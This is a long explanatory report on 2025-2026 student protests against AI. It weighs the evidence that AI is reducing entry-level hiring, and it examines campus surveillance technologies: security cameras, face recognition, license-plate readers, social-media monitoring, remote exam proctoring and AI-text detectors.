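A first job usually includes a lot of routine work. A junior programmer at an insurance company might fix small bugs, write tests and update old code while a senior colleague checks the results. The company gets this work done while training someone who will be a senior programmer in a few years.

Now suppose the company buys an AI coding agent. The senior programmer can give it the small bugs and check its fixes much as she checked the junior programmer's. The company doesn't have to fire anyone, but when the junior programmer is promoted or leaves, it doesn't hire another. If many companies do this, graduates compete for fewer openings, and those who aren't hired don't get the practice that would have qualified them for senior jobs.

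The companies would eventually need new senior programmers too, but each has a reason to let another company train them. An insurer can train a beginner for three years and then lose them to a rival that makes a better offer. AI makes this old problem worse because training beginners now means giving up a cheaper way to do the routine work.

AI could also increase hiring. If software becomes cheaper to make, companies may order more of it and need more people to design and check it. Beginners may also become more useful. *Generative AI at Work* (2023), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, found that an AI assistant helped new customer support agents far more than experienced ones, because it suggested replies like those of the best agents. An employer could then hire more beginners, since they would become productive sooner, or do the same amount of work with fewer people.

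Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has predicted more than once that AI will eliminate as many as half of entry-level white-collar jobs, according to The Next Web's *Gen Z is not booing AI* (2026). He knows more than most people about what the next models can do, but he also sells them to employers. Because his forecast also serves to advertise them, companies' actual hiring records are better evidence.

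### The Stanford payroll study

The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published the best-known evidence for the students' fear in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. Their main sample had between 3.5 million and 5 million workers each month, at firms that used ADP continuously from January 2021. The government's monthly household survey is far smaller, reaching about 60,000 households and including few 23-year-old programmers.

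To find the jobs AI was most likely to affect, the economists ranked occupations by AI exposure, a measure of how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or speed up. In their main measure, a task counts as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes without making the result worse. Software developers and customer service representatives rank high, while home health aides rank low. A high score does not mean AI will replace the worker, since a tool that halves the time a task takes might let one person do twice as much.

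The economists then split the occupations into five groups by exposure and followed employment by age from late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. By July 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 6 percent, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had grown by 6 to 9 percent. Employment of young software developers had fallen by nearly 20 percent from its late-2022 peak. The number of young home health aides had grown.

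These raw figures could be misleading if companies that employ many young programmers had a few bad years. So the economists also compared young workers in different occupations at the same company in the same month. If an insurer cut its whole staff by a tenth, the cut would affect more and less exposed occupations alike, so it would not change the comparison. On this measure, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 percent relative to the least exposed. A November 2025 revision of the paper put the relative decline at 16 percent.

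A relative decline in employment is easy to misread as the share of workers who lost their jobs. For example, if 1,000 young workers had jobs in exposed occupations in late 2022, and employment of young workers in the least exposed occupations grew by 5 percent over the following years, the same growth would have turned the 1,000 jobs into 1,050. A relative decline of 16 percent would leave 84 percent of that number, or 882. That is 118 fewer jobs than at the start and 168 fewer than there would have been with 5 percent growth.

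If the less exposed occupations had grown by 20 percent instead, the same relative decline would leave 1,008 jobs, slightly more than at the start. Neither number measures unemployment, since someone who would have become a programmer may be teaching math or studying for a master's degree.

Two other findings in the paper fit the mechanism the students fear. The economists classified occupations using Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where AI mostly does the work, but not in those where people mostly use it to learn or to check and improve their own work. Pay barely changed in either group, which suggests that companies adjusted by hiring fewer people rather than by offering beginners less.

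Brynjolfsson and his colleagues suggest that young workers suffered most because AI is good at knowledge people can write down, which is most of what a new graduate knows. An experienced programmer also knows things that may never have been written down, such as which old system breaks when somebody changes the billing code. This explanation is plausible, but companies also tend to protect their existing staff in a slowdown, whatever its cause.

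### Interest rates, remote work and other explanations

The timing suggests that AI did not cause the whole decline. Advertisements for software jobs on Indeed, a hiring site, peaked in the first half of 2022 and had already dropped steeply when ChatGPT came out that November. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, when interest rates were low and people were spending more time online. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022.

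A change in federal tax law also made programmers more expensive to employ. From 2022, companies had to deduct the cost of developing software over several years instead of all at once. In July 2025, Congress restored the immediate deduction for work done in the United States. If the tax change had been a major cause of the drop in hiring of young programmers, that hiring should have picked up afterward.

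Comparing workers within the same company addresses part of this problem. High interest rates that hurt a whole company affect its young accountants and young receptionists alike. But a company short of money may cancel new software projects while still needing receptionists. In that case, the young programmers would lose their jobs because of interest rates, but the loss would appear in the Stanford comparison as an effect of AI exposure. The economists still found the decline after excluding technology companies and computer occupations, so the slump in tech cannot be the full explanation.

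David Deming, a Harvard economist, puts more weight on remote work. He argued in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that a junior employee who works from home is worth less to an employer, presumably because it is harder to teach someone who isn't in the room. Remote work also lets a company recruit experienced people from all over the country, so it has less need to hire a local beginner. Fortune reported in May on a large academic study that also rejected AI as the main cause, although other experts doubted that the study had identified the right one.

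The effects of remote work and AI are hard to separate because they fall on many of the same jobs. AI may be able to do any work that a person can do entirely on a laptop. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found that the decline remained when they left out occupations suited to remote work. Deming's explanation could still account for some of the trouble among young programmers, who often work from home, but it does not explain the decline in jobs that require people to come in.

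### What companies that use AI have done

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), the Harvard researchers Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger ran a more direct test, using data on 62 million workers to compare companies that use AI with companies that don't. They counted a company as an adopter if it had advertised for people to bring generative AI into its operations. In April, Fortune (2026) reported their finding that junior hiring at adopters fell by nearly 8 percent within six quarters. The companies had stopped filling positions but had not fired many people, as in the example of the insurer.

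A study by the financial firm Ramp and the workforce research company Revelio Labs seemed to find the opposite. It examined AI spending and staff numbers at more than 21,000 American companies from early 2021 to early 2026. OPB reported in August that the number of entry-level workers grew by 12 percent at the companies that invested most in AI. Anders Humlum, an economist at the University of Chicago, cited this as a reason to doubt that AI is replacing entry-level workers, since companies that rely heavily on AI ought to be hiring fewer of them if it were.

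Companies don't adopt AI at random, which weakens Humlum's argument. A fast-growing company has money to spend on AI and also needs more staff, so it might increase its junior staff by 12 percent with AI when it would have increased it by 20 percent without. The same problem affects the Harvard study in reverse, because a company that wants to cut costs may both look for AI specialists and hire fewer graduates. AI would then appear to have caused a cut that managers had already decided to make.

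The two studies also define an AI company differently. One counts companies that spend money on AI subscriptions, which includes a marketing agency that buys everyone a chatbot. The Harvard study counts companies that advertise for an AI specialist, which suggests that they plan to reorganize their work. Beginners may do well at the first kind of company and badly at the second. Neither study can settle the question alone, but the Harvard one comes closer to measuring the change that students like Dolinsky fear.

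Companies' own explanations are even harder to rely on. Semafor (2026) reported that technology companies had cut 100,000 jobs in 2026 by May, when students were graduating. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had dismissed a fifth of its staff after concluding that thousands of AI agents could do those employees' work. Some companies surely replace people with AI, but an executive who has hired too many people would also rather attribute layoffs to AI than admit the mistake to investors.

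Layoffs like these hurt graduates even when no beginner loses a job, because experienced programmers start applying for the same openings. Vaishali Hireraddi, a 23-year-old graduate student at the University of California, Davis, told Semafor that she had applied for 500 jobs. The number is that high partly because applications have become so easy to send. When everyone sends hundreds, employers get far more than they can read, and each application is less likely to succeed even if the number of jobs stays the same.

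### Studies that found little effect

*Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), by Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Budget Lab at Yale University, found no sign of upheaval in the American workforce as a whole. They used the government's household survey to track how quickly the mix of occupations was changing. They calculated the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the mix that existed when ChatGPT appeared, then compared it with the share at the same point in the spread of earlier technologies, such as the personal computer and the internet.

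The mix of occupations was changing only slightly faster than in the early years of the internet, and part of the change had begun before ChatGPT. Workers in occupations exposed to AI had not become a larger share of the unemployed. The lab has repeated the analysis with newer data and reported much the same stability in its updates into early 2026.

The Yale researchers also looked at recent graduates separately and found that the jobs of those in their early twenties had begun to differ a little more from those of somewhat older graduates. AI could have caused this, but so could a slow job market, which hurts people looking for their first job. The household survey also includes too few recent graduates for a small change to mean much.

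The Stanford and Yale findings can both be right. If 3 million of the country's roughly 160 million workers were young people in the most exposed occupations, a 16 percent shortfall would be 480,000 jobs. That would be a serious problem for one generation of graduates, but it would be only 0.3 percent of all employment, too little to stand out in a measure of the whole workforce. Stanford's figure therefore doesn't prove that AI is destroying work in general, but computer science majors shouldn't be reassured by Yale's.

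For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, accounting and customer support. Most employers were encouraging staff to use chatbots by then, and users reported saving about 3 percent of their working time. But the economists found no effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and they could rule out an average effect larger than 1 percent.

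This is good evidence that chatbots had not yet changed the working lives of the people using them. It is much weaker evidence about graduates, because the main comparison followed people who already had jobs in those occupations. If a Danish accounting firm gave all its accountants a chatbot and then hired one trainee instead of two, the accountants' pay and hours might not change.

The surveys also date from 2023 and 2024. Chatbots then could draft an email or suggest a few lines of code, but the worker still had to put the pieces together. The AI agents that companies use now can take on a whole programming task, which is much closer to what employers pay junior programmers to do. Humlum remained doubtful in August 2026, but the evidence he gave OPB was the Ramp and Revelio study, whose results may reflect which companies choose to buy AI.

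In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory measured occupations' exposure to AI by combining what AI can do with records of what people use Claude for at work. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in the most exposed occupations since late 2022. But the rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds started new jobs in those occupations had fallen by about 14 percent, a result that was only just statistically significant. Anthropic's commercial interest could bias the findings in either direction, since the company wants employers to believe that Claude can do the work and the public to believe that nobody will suffer. However, the decline in hiring is close to the Stanford result and comes from a different source, the government's household survey.

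Research at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas also suggests that the problem lies in getting hired. Tyler Atkinson and Shane Yamco reported in January 2026 that young people's employment in AI-exposed occupations had dropped mostly because fewer of them were moving into those jobs from outside the workforce, for example from college. Layoffs played little part. Citing another Dallas Fed paper from early 2026, The Next Web reported that the unemployment gap between entry-level and experienced workers had widened sharply since the pandemic in occupations where AI could substitute for people.

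### Unemployment among recent graduates

Recent graduates are having a hard time, whatever the cause. Their unemployment rate reached 5.7 percent in the last quarter of 2025, according to Fortune, while the rate for the whole workforce was roughly 4.5 percent. In May 2026, Fortune reported that unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 27 was at its highest in a dozen years. That can only be true if it leaves out the pandemic, because the rate was more than twice as high for a time in 2020.

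Another 42.5 percent were underemployed, meaning they worked in jobs that don't usually require a degree. That was the highest share since 2020. Underemployment has been common among new graduates for decades, so most of it has nothing to do with AI. Many of these graduates will move into better jobs within a few years, as earlier graduates did.

For most of the past few decades, recent college graduates had a lower unemployment rate than the country as a whole. They lost that advantage before ChatGPT came out, so AI can't have started the trend, although it may have prolonged it. Fortune's description of a rate above the national one as something that almost never happens to recent graduates is therefore out of date. College graduates are still less likely to be unemployed than people of the same age without a degree.

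Computer science graduates had particular trouble finding work even before the latest coding agents. In 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York published unemployment rates for recent graduates, based on a 2023 census survey. The rate was 6.1 percent in computer science and 7.5 percent in computer engineering, compared with 3.2 percent in philosophy. Given the 2023 data, the higher rates probably reflect the end of the pandemic hiring boom more than AI.

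About one in six computer science graduates who found work was underemployed, meaning in a job that didn't need a degree. That was far below the share for graduates in general. A student such as Dolinsky therefore faced a higher risk of having no job at first than many humanities students did, but a much lower risk of being underemployed. If AI is now removing junior programming jobs, underemployment should rise as well, as programmers settle for other work.

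### Coding and mathematics

Dolinsky studied computer science and math, two of the subjects where AI has advanced furthest. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, according to the news site Infobae. Engineers there increasingly direct and review the code instead of writing it line by line.

The figure doesn't show that nine in ten programming jobs are about to disappear, though a student could easily conclude that. Anthropic also reported that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If the two numbers measure the same thing, even the tenth that Claude didn't write could be several times what an engineer produced in 2024. Much of the extra code is probably work that nobody would have paid a person to do, so the amount of code is a poor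 guide to how many people a company needs.

The change in what engineers do is more worrying for beginners. Reviewing code takes judgment, which people have traditionally gained by writing a lot of code and having senior colleagues catch their mistakes. A company whose engineers mostly review code has fewer easy tasks to give a graduate. It could still hire graduates and teach them to review from the start, but that would take up senior staff's time. Anthropic is an unusual employer, though, with early access to its own models and strong reasons to use them. An insurer or a state agency with old software and strict rules will probably take longer to change.

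Young mathematicians have become more pessimistic very quickly. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three researchers at MIT, asked graduate students and postdocs about AI for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), which they published in late October. About 70 percent said that their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. (A postdoc is a temporary research job between a doctorate and a permanent post.)

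The survey had 268 respondents from nearly 60 institutions, fewer than five per institution on average. People who were upset about AI had more reason to answer, which could make the 70 percent too high. But nearly all the answers came in before October 6, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results, so the mood may have worsened before the survey was published.

The survey's larger limit is that it recorded what young mathematicians expected, not how many lost a post. Universities hire mathematicians to teach as well as to prove theorems, and they plan permanent jobs years in advance. A department that needs someone to teach calculus to 300 engineers will still need that person next fall. But young mathematicians compete for those posts mainly through their research, and hiring committees now find it harder to tell how much of a proof came from the applicant. Their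 fear is reasonable, though hiring figures cannot yet confirm it.

### Which graduates have most reason to worry

The evidence best supports Dolinsky's version of the fear, which was specifically about coding and entry-level jobs. AI can do much of a junior programmer's routine work. Payroll records, the household survey and the Harvard data on companies all show fewer young people getting into the jobs that AI can do. Each source has a weakness, but it would take a lot of coincidences for interest rates and remote work alone to explain all three. AI probably caused part of the decline, but nobody has shown how much.

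The fear that AI will leave graduates in general without work has much less support. Graduates' trouble finding work began before ChatGPT, and most recent graduates do have jobs. A Purchase student who wants to dance professionally faces terrible odds, but AI didn't create them. Students at Florida A&M who worried about job opportunities might have had good reasons if they were training as programmers, but weak ones if they were training as nurses.

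Evidence on the last step of the mechanism, the loss of skills that people learn in their first jobs, will take years to collect. The people who started looking for work after ChatGPT came out have only just reached their late twenties. But earlier recessions give some idea of what to expect. In *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (2012), Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz followed Canadian men who graduated in bad years. They started out earning about 9 percent less than men who graduated in better years, and the gap took around a decade to close.

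Graduates who entered the job market when companies weren't hiring caught up largely by moving to better employers once hiring resumed. A graduate shut out by AI may not get that chance, because neither an economic recovery nor a freeze on new models would make AI agents worse at junior work.

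## The worry about surveillance

The clearest evidence that students worried about surveillance comes from Florida A&M, where White listed surveillance and privacy among the students' concerns. White did not name those students or explain who they thought was watching them. They could have meant the federal government, the police, a future employer or the university. Reporters do not seem to have quoted any walkout participant on surveillance.

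The three students News 12 named in New York talked about jobs, learning and the lack of regulation. Irreplaceable included "our privacy" in its slogan but did not specify whom it wanted privacy from. Boston organizers did not list surveillance among the rally's topics, even though MIT was then in a dispute over security cameras.

In May, ThePrint's *Northeastern, Columbia and more* (2026) named surveillance as one of the causes of earlier campus protests against AI, but the Columbia student it quoted talked about pollution, misinformation and jobs. People may find surveillance harder to describe than a lost job because they rarely know when a system has recorded them or who has looked at the data.

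Two MIT students had raised more specific concerns in April, although there is no sign that either joined the walkout. Evan Lofink feared the university would use its new cameras against student demonstrators, and said tracking systems and police had already assisted in "witch hunts against student protestors." Jayna Ekelmann understood why MIT wanted the cameras but doubted they would prevent anything.

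### Cameras and face recognition at MIT

Lofink and Ekelmann were responding to a project that The Tech's *Amid security concerns, MIT to spend over $3 million* (2026) had uncovered. MIT was installing more than 500 cameras in academic buildings, residence halls and outdoor areas along Memorial Drive. The work had begun in November 2025, during budget cuts that had frozen most staff hiring and effectively closed several libraries.

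The security camera models MIT bought can analyze the video they record, using software that detects people and objects and sorts them into categories. According to the specifications, it can classify people by gender, age and clothing color from up to 35 feet away, and detect loitering, crowds and face masks. With those functions switched on, a security officer could presumably search for everyone in a red jacket without watching hours of video.

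Face recognition goes further because it is used to identify people. The software turns a face into a list of numbers and compares it with the numbers for photographs in a database, such as driver's license pictures. It then gives a police officer or security analyst the closest matches. The Tech wrote that the cameras could recognize faces, while MIT's *Campus Security Cameras*, a Q&A page, says they have no facial recognition capabilities. Both could be right if The Tech meant that the cameras detect faces without identifying people.

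Face recognition makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), by Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports tests of 189 algorithms. Many were 10 to 100 times as likely to confuse two people from one demographic group as two people from another. In tests with American police photographs, Black, Asian and Native American people had higher rates of false matches than white people. The best algorithms showed much smaller differences, and the technology has improved since.

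Even a very accurate face recognition system can produce false matches when it searches a large database. If the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million, a search of 10 million license photographs will return about ten innocent people. Police may then treat one of them as the culprit. Detroit police did this in 2020 when they arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches, after software had matched a blurry store video to his old license photograph. Under a 2024 settlement, they can no longer arrest someone based on a match alone.

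MIT's spokesperson, Kimberly Allen, told The Tech that the cameras were part of regular efforts to promote campus security and that the university kept the data for up to 30 days unless it granted an exception. MIT later explained that theft, vandalism and property damage had exposed gaps in coverage. There is some evidence that cameras help with such crimes. *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (2019), a review of 40 years of studies by Eric Piza, Brandon Welsh and colleagues, found that crime fell by about 13 percent where cameras went up, compared with similar places without them. The benefits were clearest in parking lots, and the review found no significant effect on violent crime. Ekelmann's doubts about cameras in hallways were therefore reasonable, but a camera that fails to prevent a theft can still help police solve it.

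Lofink's fear had some basis too. MIT's information technology policies forbid using the cameras for disciplinary matters, but The Tech found from recordings of police radio that campus police had repeatedly used video to identify suspects, including members of the university. This may not have broken the rule, since a police investigation is not a disciplinary hearing, but police could still identify students at a sit-in the same way.

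The dispute was still going on two weeks before the walkout, when *MIT professors bedazzle cameras to protest expanding surveillance network* (Metcalf, 2026) reported that tenured faculty were decorating the cameras with rhinestones and googly eyes. They objected to the cameras and to the possibility that MIT would add AI to them. Tenured professors could protest at less risk to their careers than the students Lofink was worried about.

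MIT has since dropped the idea of using AI with the cameras. Its executive vice president, Glen Shor, discussed the program at a faculty meeting on October 21, the day after the walkout. The protest probably had little to do with the decision, since the university had set up an advisory group of professors, staff, students and postdocs over the summer. MIT attributed its decision partly to "growing concerns about the pace of AI's development," which was also the Boston organizers' complaint.

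MIT also says it never used AI to observe or analyze activity on campus. The Tech had reported that an AI program called Ai-RGUS would monitor the cameras continually, but the program checks them for faults, such as a blocked or blurry lens, and does not track people. The cameras are staying, and if the published specifications are correct, MIT could turn on AI analysis later. The university has no plans to revisit the question, so students are relying on the administration's promise.

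### License-plate readers and who can search them

An automated license-plate reader photographs every car that passes. Software reads the plate and, in newer systems, records details such as the car's make and color. The system stores this information with the time and place, often for 30 days, and alerts the police if the plate is on a list of stolen or wanted vehicles. Officers can also search the stored records, and those shared by other towns, to see where a car has been.

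Flock Safety, the best-known supplier of these cameras in the United States, has made such searches possible across the country. An article by the technology news site 404 Media, reposted by Poliverso, reported that U.S. Customs and Border Protection regularly searched more than 80,000 Flock cameras. The article relied on data from three police departments. A town that buys cameras to find stolen cars might therefore end up helping federal agents look for immigrants.

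This kind of access would matter at Florida A&M, where students were already protesting the campus police's 287(g) agreement with ICE. Capital B reported that the university signed the agreement in the spring of 2025 and that members of Students for a Democratic Society began a social media campaign about it that October. It is unclear whether FAMU's police use plate readers.

Police in Cambridge, home of MIT and Harvard, had approval to install Flock readers in 2025. The Massachusetts Pirate Party (2025), a small party that campaigns for privacy, said the plan was for Central Square only but that Flock had also asked to put a camera at an intersection well outside it. The city ended its contract with Flock that December, after accusing the company of installing two cameras without the city's knowledge. Lofink wanted MIT to follow the city's example.

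Camera surveillance in the city continued after the Flock contract ended. Police also had six ordinary surveillance cameras along five blocks of Massachusetts Avenue, The Harvard Crimson's *Cambridge Police Install Surveillance Cameras in Central Square for Pilot Program* reported. Students walking from MIT to Central Square could pass from the university's cameras to the city's within minutes.

Other places have also turned against Flock. DeFlock, a group that opposes the cameras, counted at least 100 cities that had deactivated plate readers or canceled contracts with Flock or similar companies, according to OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026). Warwick, New York, ended its contract a week before the walkouts. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) told OPB that the opposition included Trump supporters as well as people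 on the left. Irreplaceable's left-leaning coalition might find allies on this issue who would be hard to recruit on others.

Garrett Langley, Flock's chief executive, argued that people who dislike the cameras should go to their city council instead of vandalizing the cameras. Going to the council worked in some cities. In Denver, the council unanimously rejected an extension of the city's contract in May 2025, but Mayor Mike Johnston kept the cameras running under a smaller deal that did not need its approval.

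Plate readers also make mistakes. Jason Potts, a police officer in Vallejo, California, found in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Automatic License Plate Readers* (2018) that more than a third of the alerts from fixed cameras were misreads. Wanted cars are so rare that a few misreads among thousands of passing vehicles can make up a large share of the alerts, so this figure is not the error rate for all plates.

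An accurate plate reading can also mislead police. In 2020, officers in Aurora, a Denver suburb, held a mother and four girls at gunpoint because their car had the same plate number as a stolen motorcycle from Montana. In 2025, a police sergeant in another suburb wrongly accused Chrisanna Elser of stealing a package, partly because Flock cameras had correctly recorded her truck nearby. Elser cleared herself with video from her vehicle and other records.

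The strongest case for plate readers comes from a December 2025 investigation. A gunman killed two students at Brown University and, two days later, the MIT professor Nuno Loureiro. A man who had encountered the gunman near Brown described the gunman's car, and police used Flock cameras to help trace it. They found him dead in New Hampshire five days after the first shooting. The witness provided the essential lead, but the search might have taken longer without the cameras.

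That investigation does not show that police need to keep records of everyone's movements for a month, because officers were looking for a car that had been in the area only days earlier. New Hampshire requires police to delete a plate reading within three minutes unless it leads to a match. Such a rule protects other drivers, but it would have prevented police from looking up where the gunman's car had already been. Keeping records for a week and requiring outside agencies to get a warrant to search them would preserve most of the benefit in a case like this while limiting what immigration agents could learn.

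### Monitoring social media

To monitor social media, a company or government agency collects public posts by keyword, location or account name, and software flags those that seem threatening or otherwise relevant. A campus police officer, administrator or federal official then reads the flagged posts and decides whether to investigate the people who wrote them.

Colleges usually justify monitoring social media posts as a way to prevent shootings and suicides. But in 2022, *The Dallas Morning News* reported that at least 37 colleges had used one such service, Social Sentinel, since 2015, and that some had used it to watch protests. Few posts come from people who are about to hurt anyone, and software has trouble with jokes, song lyrics and slang, so most alerts are likely to be false. There seems to be no reliable published error rate for the systems colleges use.

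International students have more to fear from the federal government. In March 2025, the news site Axios reported that the State Department planned to use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support of Hamas. That month, masked immigration agents arrested Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish graduate student at Tufts, near her home in Somerville. She had co-written an opinion article in the student newspaper criticizing the university's response to the war in Gaza.

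Some residents connected her arrest to local police technology. In Cambridge Day's *Organization has concerns about ShotSpotter, surveillance tech in Cambridge and Somerville* (2025), activists wrote that the arrest had led them to question whether the two cities' sanctuary laws protected immigrants. ShotSpotter uses microphones to locate gunfire, so it is very unlikely to have identified the author of a newspaper article.

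There is no good evidence that AI identified Öztürk either. In a lawsuit over the arrests of student activists, a federal official testified that many of the names his team investigated had come from Canary Mission, a website that publishes profiles of critics of Israel. People can compile such a list by reading student newspapers. AI would make it much cheaper to check what every student visa holder has written, including those who have written only to a few friends.

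PEN America, which defends free expression, discussed cameras, face recognition and social media screening at an April 2026 event on campus surveillance. The group noted that these concerns were much older than generative AI. Colleges and police already own the surveillance systems, so a freeze on new models would not shut those systems down.

### Software that watches exams

Remote proctoring software monitors students who take exams at home. It records the webcam, microphone and screen, and may prompt the student to show the room before starting. The software flags events that might indicate cheating, such as a second voice or a face that disappears from view. A professor or an employee of the proctoring company can then review the recording.

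Colleges adopted this software widely during the pandemic, when they could not hold exams in person. They still have a reason to use it in online courses, because honest students lose out if others can look up the answers. But the software may be poor at catching cheaters. Laura Bergmans and colleagues at the University of Twente in the Netherlands tested Proctorio, one of the best-known products, by asking 30 students to take a proctored exam and telling six of them to cheat (*On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, 2021). Proctorio flagged none of the six, and a person who checked the recordings caught one.

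Six cheaters are too few for a precise estimate, and the product may have improved since. The researchers also thought proctoring could still discourage cheating, much as a placebo can help a patient who believes in it. Students who learn how little the software catches would have less reason to be deterred, but it would still film them in their bedrooms.

The software can also treat students unequally. *Racial, Skin Tone, and Sex Disparities in Automated Proctoring Software* (2022), by Deborah Yoder-Himes and colleagues, examined its use in a biology course at the University of Louisville. The software was more likely to flag students with darker skin for possible cheating, although the researchers found no matching difference in actual cheating.

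In 2022, a federal judge ruled that Cleveland State University had violated student Aaron Ogletree's constitutional right to privacy by scanning his bedroom before a chemistry test. The Constitution limits searches by government bodies, so the reasoning could help students at public colleges such as FAMU or SUNY Purchase, but not at private ones such as Northeastern or Fordham.

### Detectors of AI-written text

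A professor who suspects that a student used a chatbot can run the essay through an AI-text detector. The software is trained on large numbers of human and AI-written passages to recognize patterns of wording typical of each. It gives the essay a score, often the percentage of the text that AI probably wrote, and the professor then decides whether to accuse the student.

A detector with a 1 percent false-positive rate will wrongly flag 100 of 10,000 honest essays, each by a different student at a university. How much a professor should trust a flag also depends on how many other students cheated. The table adds different numbers of AI-written essays to the 10,000 honest ones, on the assumption that the detector catches 80 percent of the AI-written essays.

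| AI-written essays added | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 100 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 100 | 11% |
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 100 | 2% |

If few students cheat, a flagged student is probably innocent. If a third of the essays are AI-written, nearly every flag is correct, but the same 100 honest students still face an accusation. Professors don't know which row describes their class. A Lumina Foundation-Gallup study cited by ThePrint found that 57 percent of American college students used AI for coursework at least weekly, but the rules may have allowed much of that use.

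The risk also grows over the course of a degree. A student who submits 40 honest essays, each with an independent 1 percent chance of a wrong flag, has about a 33 percent chance of at least one. In practice, the errors are probably not independent, because a student whose style resembles a chatbot's may get flagged repeatedly while most classmates never do.

Students writing in a second language may be especially vulnerable. *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-native English Writers* (2023), by Weixin Liang and colleagues, tested seven detectors. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61 percent of 91 essays written for an English proficiency test, but they made few mistakes on essays by American eighth graders. Many early detectors looked for predictable wording, and people with a smaller vocabulary tend to write more predictably.

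Newer detectors can be much more accurate. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested three commercial detectors and an older free one on nearly 2,000 human-written passages and AI versions of them. The best, Pangram, had error rates close to zero on most kinds of text, while the free detector did far worse. The 2023 results are therefore not a reason to dismiss every detector. But students rarely choose which one a professor uses, and new chatbots or programs that disguise AI writing could make these results outdated.

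Colleges do have a problem that detectors might help with. In *A Real-World Test of Artificial Intelligence Infiltration of a University Examinations System* (2024), Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading in England report secretly submitting AI-written answers to real exams in five psychology courses. Graders failed to flag 94 percent of these answers. Without some check, students who do their own work may get lower grades than those who don't.

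Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector in 2023 because it decided the risk to honest students was too great. Turnitin claimed a false-positive rate below 1 percent, but Vanderbilt calculated that a 1 percent rate would have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers it had submitted the year before. MIT's business school advises its teachers that AI detectors don't work. That is too sweeping for the best products, but it is sensible advice for a professor who would otherwise treat a score as proof.

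A professor can ask a flagged student to explain the essay in person or show earlier drafts. Some companies now sell software that records how a student writes a document, including what they paste in. The recording could help an honest student answer a false accusation, but it also gives the college a much more detailed record of the student's work. An essay written by hand in class avoids both the detector and the recording, though it can't replace a research paper that takes weeks to write.

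## The worry about how colleges adopt AI

Students at SUNY Purchase talked about education more than the other walkout participants reporters quoted. Zoe Marks, a senior, told News 12 that people could no longer read or write. "People can't write basic essays," she said, adding that they needed AI to do it for them. Other students there worried about AI's effect on learning and cognitive development.

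Marks was exaggerating, but American students' reading had been getting worse. In 2024, 32 percent of high school seniors scored below the basic level on the federal government's national reading test, the highest share since the test began in 1992. The share was already 30 percent in 2019, before ChatGPT existed, so AI did not start the decline. But most students in Marks's year entered college in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, and have always had the option of using it for college essays.

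In the published interview, Marks did not propose a remedy for the problem she described. She might have wanted her college to ban AI, set rules for it or teach people to use it better. At Florida A&M, White did not list education among the students' worries, and the speaker who raised it in Boston was the president of a teachers union. Other student protests and campaigns show more clearly what students want from their colleges.

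### Bans, rules and lessons in using AI

Some students want colleges to keep AI out of teaching, or at least to stop paying for it. On the day of the national walkout, students at San Diego State University protested at the student union against their university system's contract with OpenAI, according to Hyson (2026), in *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI*. It is unclear whether they considered themselves part of the walkout. Their signs covered many concerns about AI, but the California State University system could meet their demand by itself.

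Other students want limits. In November, The College Fix's *Stanford students demand in-class quizzes to combat AI cheating* (2026) described students asking for more tests, presumably because classmates who used AI at home were getting better grades for less work. (The College Fix is a conservative news site that often criticizes universities, but this story does not obviously favor its politics.) That month, students at Eastern Illinois University wanted faculty rules on AI (Palmer, 2026, in *New in AI*). Quincy Aust, the Fordham freshman who walked out and called AI dangerous and unregulated, may agree with them, although Aust was talking about the technology in general.

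High school students have tried writing such rules themselves. In July, *Adults have struggled to set rules for AI in school* (Turner, 2026) described about 100 teenagers who played senators at the Edward M. Kennedy Institute in Boston, a museum with a replica of the Senate chamber. They considered whether students should be able to use AI on assignments and tests and who should teach them about it, then voted on a policy.

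A third group wants more access to AI and help in using it. Caleb Okereke, a doctoral student at Northeastern, said that Claude had "completely changed how I approach my work" and that students could help shape what AI becomes. The university quoted him in its announcement of its deal with Anthropic, where it was unlikely to quote a critic. News coverage of protests has the opposite bias, since students who are happy with AI have no reason to attend.

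Surveys of how many students use AI don't show which group is larger. In the Lumina Foundation-Gallup study that ThePrint cited, about one in five college students used AI for coursework every day, but some of them may dislike it and feel they have to keep up. Brooklyn Tyner, a Columbia undergraduate, called ChatGPT a "cheating machine," and a student could agree with her and still use it to finish a lab report.

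### The campus protests of May 2026

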